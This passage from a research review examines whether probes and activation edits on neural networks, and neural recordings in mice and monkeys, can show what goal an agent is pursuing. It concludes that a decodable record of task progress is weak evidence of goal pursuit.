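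Agents rarely earned high reward when the probe failed to decode the state, doing so in only 2 of 106 such automata. But one couldn't tell from low reward alone what had gone wrong. An agent that had to make the sequence end in 1000 achieved 41 percent of the best possible result, although the probe could decode the state well. Another that had to produce valid barcode checksums also did badly, and the probe did no better than chance. Allchin had rewarded both agents only for reaching accepting states, but an observer might think that neither cared much about those states.

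Allchin then edited the activations along the direction the probe had found. In seven agents that had also learned to predict the state during training, the edit produced the action the automaton's rules implied in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random edits. In five agents trained only on reward, which had to make the sequence end in 101, the edit produced the implied action in 4 to 47 percent of cases, and in two of them it worked no better than a random edit. Agents with the same training and a decodable state can therefore differ in how much that state affects their actions.

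A small trial with the language model Qwen2.5 separates tracking progress from pursuing a goal even more clearly. The model didn't know the automaton's rules and couldn't reason in text. Before any training on the task, a probe identified which of seven states the automaton was in with 87 percent accuracy after eight symbols, although the model earned little more reward than random play would. Later in training, one copy's reward fell below the random-play level while the probe still reached 78 percent accuracy. A record of progress toward a goal is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing that goal.

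### Progress cells in mice

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, looked for progress signals in animals. They trained 13 mice to collect water from four of the nine places in a small maze, in the repeating order A, B, C, D. The places changed from task to task, but the loop stayed the same. Unlike in the labyrinth recordings, the researchers knew which stage of the task each mouse had reached. Experienced mice often went straight from D to A on the first round of a new task, before they had any evidence that water was back at A.

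The researchers recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice and found that 74 percent were tuned to the mouse's progress toward the next reward. One of these cells might fire during the last third of a trip, whether that is the last three seconds of a nine-second trip or the last five of a 15-second trip. The cells kept this tuning when the rewards moved.

This signal gives progress within a stage but doesn't identify the stage. Some neurons also fired most during a particular stage, such as the trip from B to C, and 78 percent of those fired most during the same stage in a later session of the same task. Only 24 percent did so in a new task, where chance would give 25 percent. A probe that relied on these neurons to identify the stage in one task would therefore probably misidentify it in the next.

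A different kind of record did carry over. Some neurons fired at a fixed point in the loop after a particular event, such as three stages after the mouse found water at location 6. Together, these neurons keep track of the mouse's recent steps. Their activity also predicted, often tens of seconds ahead, whether the mouse would return to the location of that event, even after the researchers accounted for its choices in the previous ten rounds. This evidence is correlational, and El-Gaby and colleagues suggest that future experiments could manipulate selected neurons to test whether they control the choices.

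Animals can also track progress through plans they set themselves. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* describes monkeys that repeatedly chose to save a reward until they decided to spend it. Some neurons became more active with each choice to save, even though nothing external marked the monkey's progress. Their activity rose more steeply when the monkey was going to save fewer times before spending.

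### Which stages should a probe look for?

A researcher needs a list of the task's stages to train a probe for progress, and that list depends on the goal. This makes the method circular when the researcher is trying to discover the goal. El-Gaby and colleagues could measure progress toward the next water reward because they had placed the rewards themselves.

Probes can work very well when the list is correct. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the task's automaton was known, and a linear probe recovered its state with over 99 percent accuracy in two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot.

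But an accurate probe may not be measuring progress toward the agent's goal. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) examines a model that controls a robot from images and a written instruction. A probe explained 95 percent of the variation in task progress, but its output barely changed when the researchers gave the model a different instruction. The probe had probably learned how far along the scene looked. They retrained it with examples that labeled the robot's movements as no progress toward the new instruction. The new probe responded to the instruction, but it explained only 33 percent of the variation on the original task, partly because these labels were approximate.

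Okcu and colleagues found a similar problem with values in a separate test. A value model fitted to the language model's actual moves predicted 45 percent of them, while one fitted to the best moves for reaching the goal predicted 96 percent of those. The activations contained enough information to work out the best moves, whether or not the language model made them. A probe trained on the best moves for some other goal might also succeed, even if the agent didn't have that goal.

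A causal test can reject a wrong list of stages, by the same logic as taking away the robot courier's mail. If an observer changes the robot's internal record from "mail collected" to "mail not collected", the robot should turn back only if collecting the mail is part of its task. However, a robot with the mail task will also keep going if the edit fails, as the single-layer edits by Arghal and colleagues did. The observer should therefore first try the edit on a copy of the robot known to have the mail task.

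This test covers only the stages the observer has thought of. A signal like the one in mouse frontal cortex might reveal others, because it carries over between tasks. A researcher could train a decoder on tasks with known rewards and then apply it to an animal whose goals are unknown. Whenever the signal reached its end and started again, the animal would probably have reached a place it treats as a goal. The decoder still couldn't show whether the animal wanted to reach that place for its own sake or as a step toward something else.

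### Finding stages without labels

Some methods don't need a list of stages. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that extracts an automaton from a recurrent network. Researchers feed the network sequences of symbols and record its hidden activations after each sequence. If two sequences lead to the same activations, the network will respond identically to any symbols that follow, so the two count as one state. The automaton is complete once every symbol, from every state, leads to a state already found.

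The extracted states are unlabeled. Like the nodes of a reward machine recovered from behavior, they can reflect memory unrelated to progress, or separate goals instead of stages of one goal.

Groups found without labels may not match categories people recognize. Okcu and colleagues sorted the activations for reasoning sentences into 12 clusters, then compared the clusters with labels for each sentence's function, such as reading the map or solving the problem. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), the agreement was 0.13.

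Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, had more success on tasks with a clear structure. They trained networks to predict the moves of simulated agents that visited colored places in a set order. The training data contained no rewards or subgoals, yet linear probes could decode an agent's current subgoal from the network's activations. The researchers then added a second network to steer the first one's activations. Without subgoal labels, it learned separate controls that each led to a particular subgoal, and when to switch between them. Steering worked best in the middle layers, although the subgoals remained easy to decode up to the last layer.

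This avoids the circularity only in part. Kobayashi and colleagues built their tasks from subgoals that recurred in different orders, and checked the method's findings against the true subgoals. A habitual detour that served no goal might also produce its own control. The first network learned to predict other agents, so its activations represent an inference about their subgoals, not the agents' own memory. An observer could therefore use the method without access to an agent's internals, but would face the same ambiguities as anyone else who sees only behavior.

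Sen Sharma and colleagues avoid a fixed list of answers by having a language model describe its own activity. They copy the output of the 122 attention heads into a second run of the same model and ask it what operation is taking place. The description matched the next subtask about 60 percent of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90 percent at the indentation just before the subtask began. However, they had used known operations to find the heads, and each prompt listed the subtasks. A description such as "collect the mail" also doesn't show whether the step belongs to a longer task.
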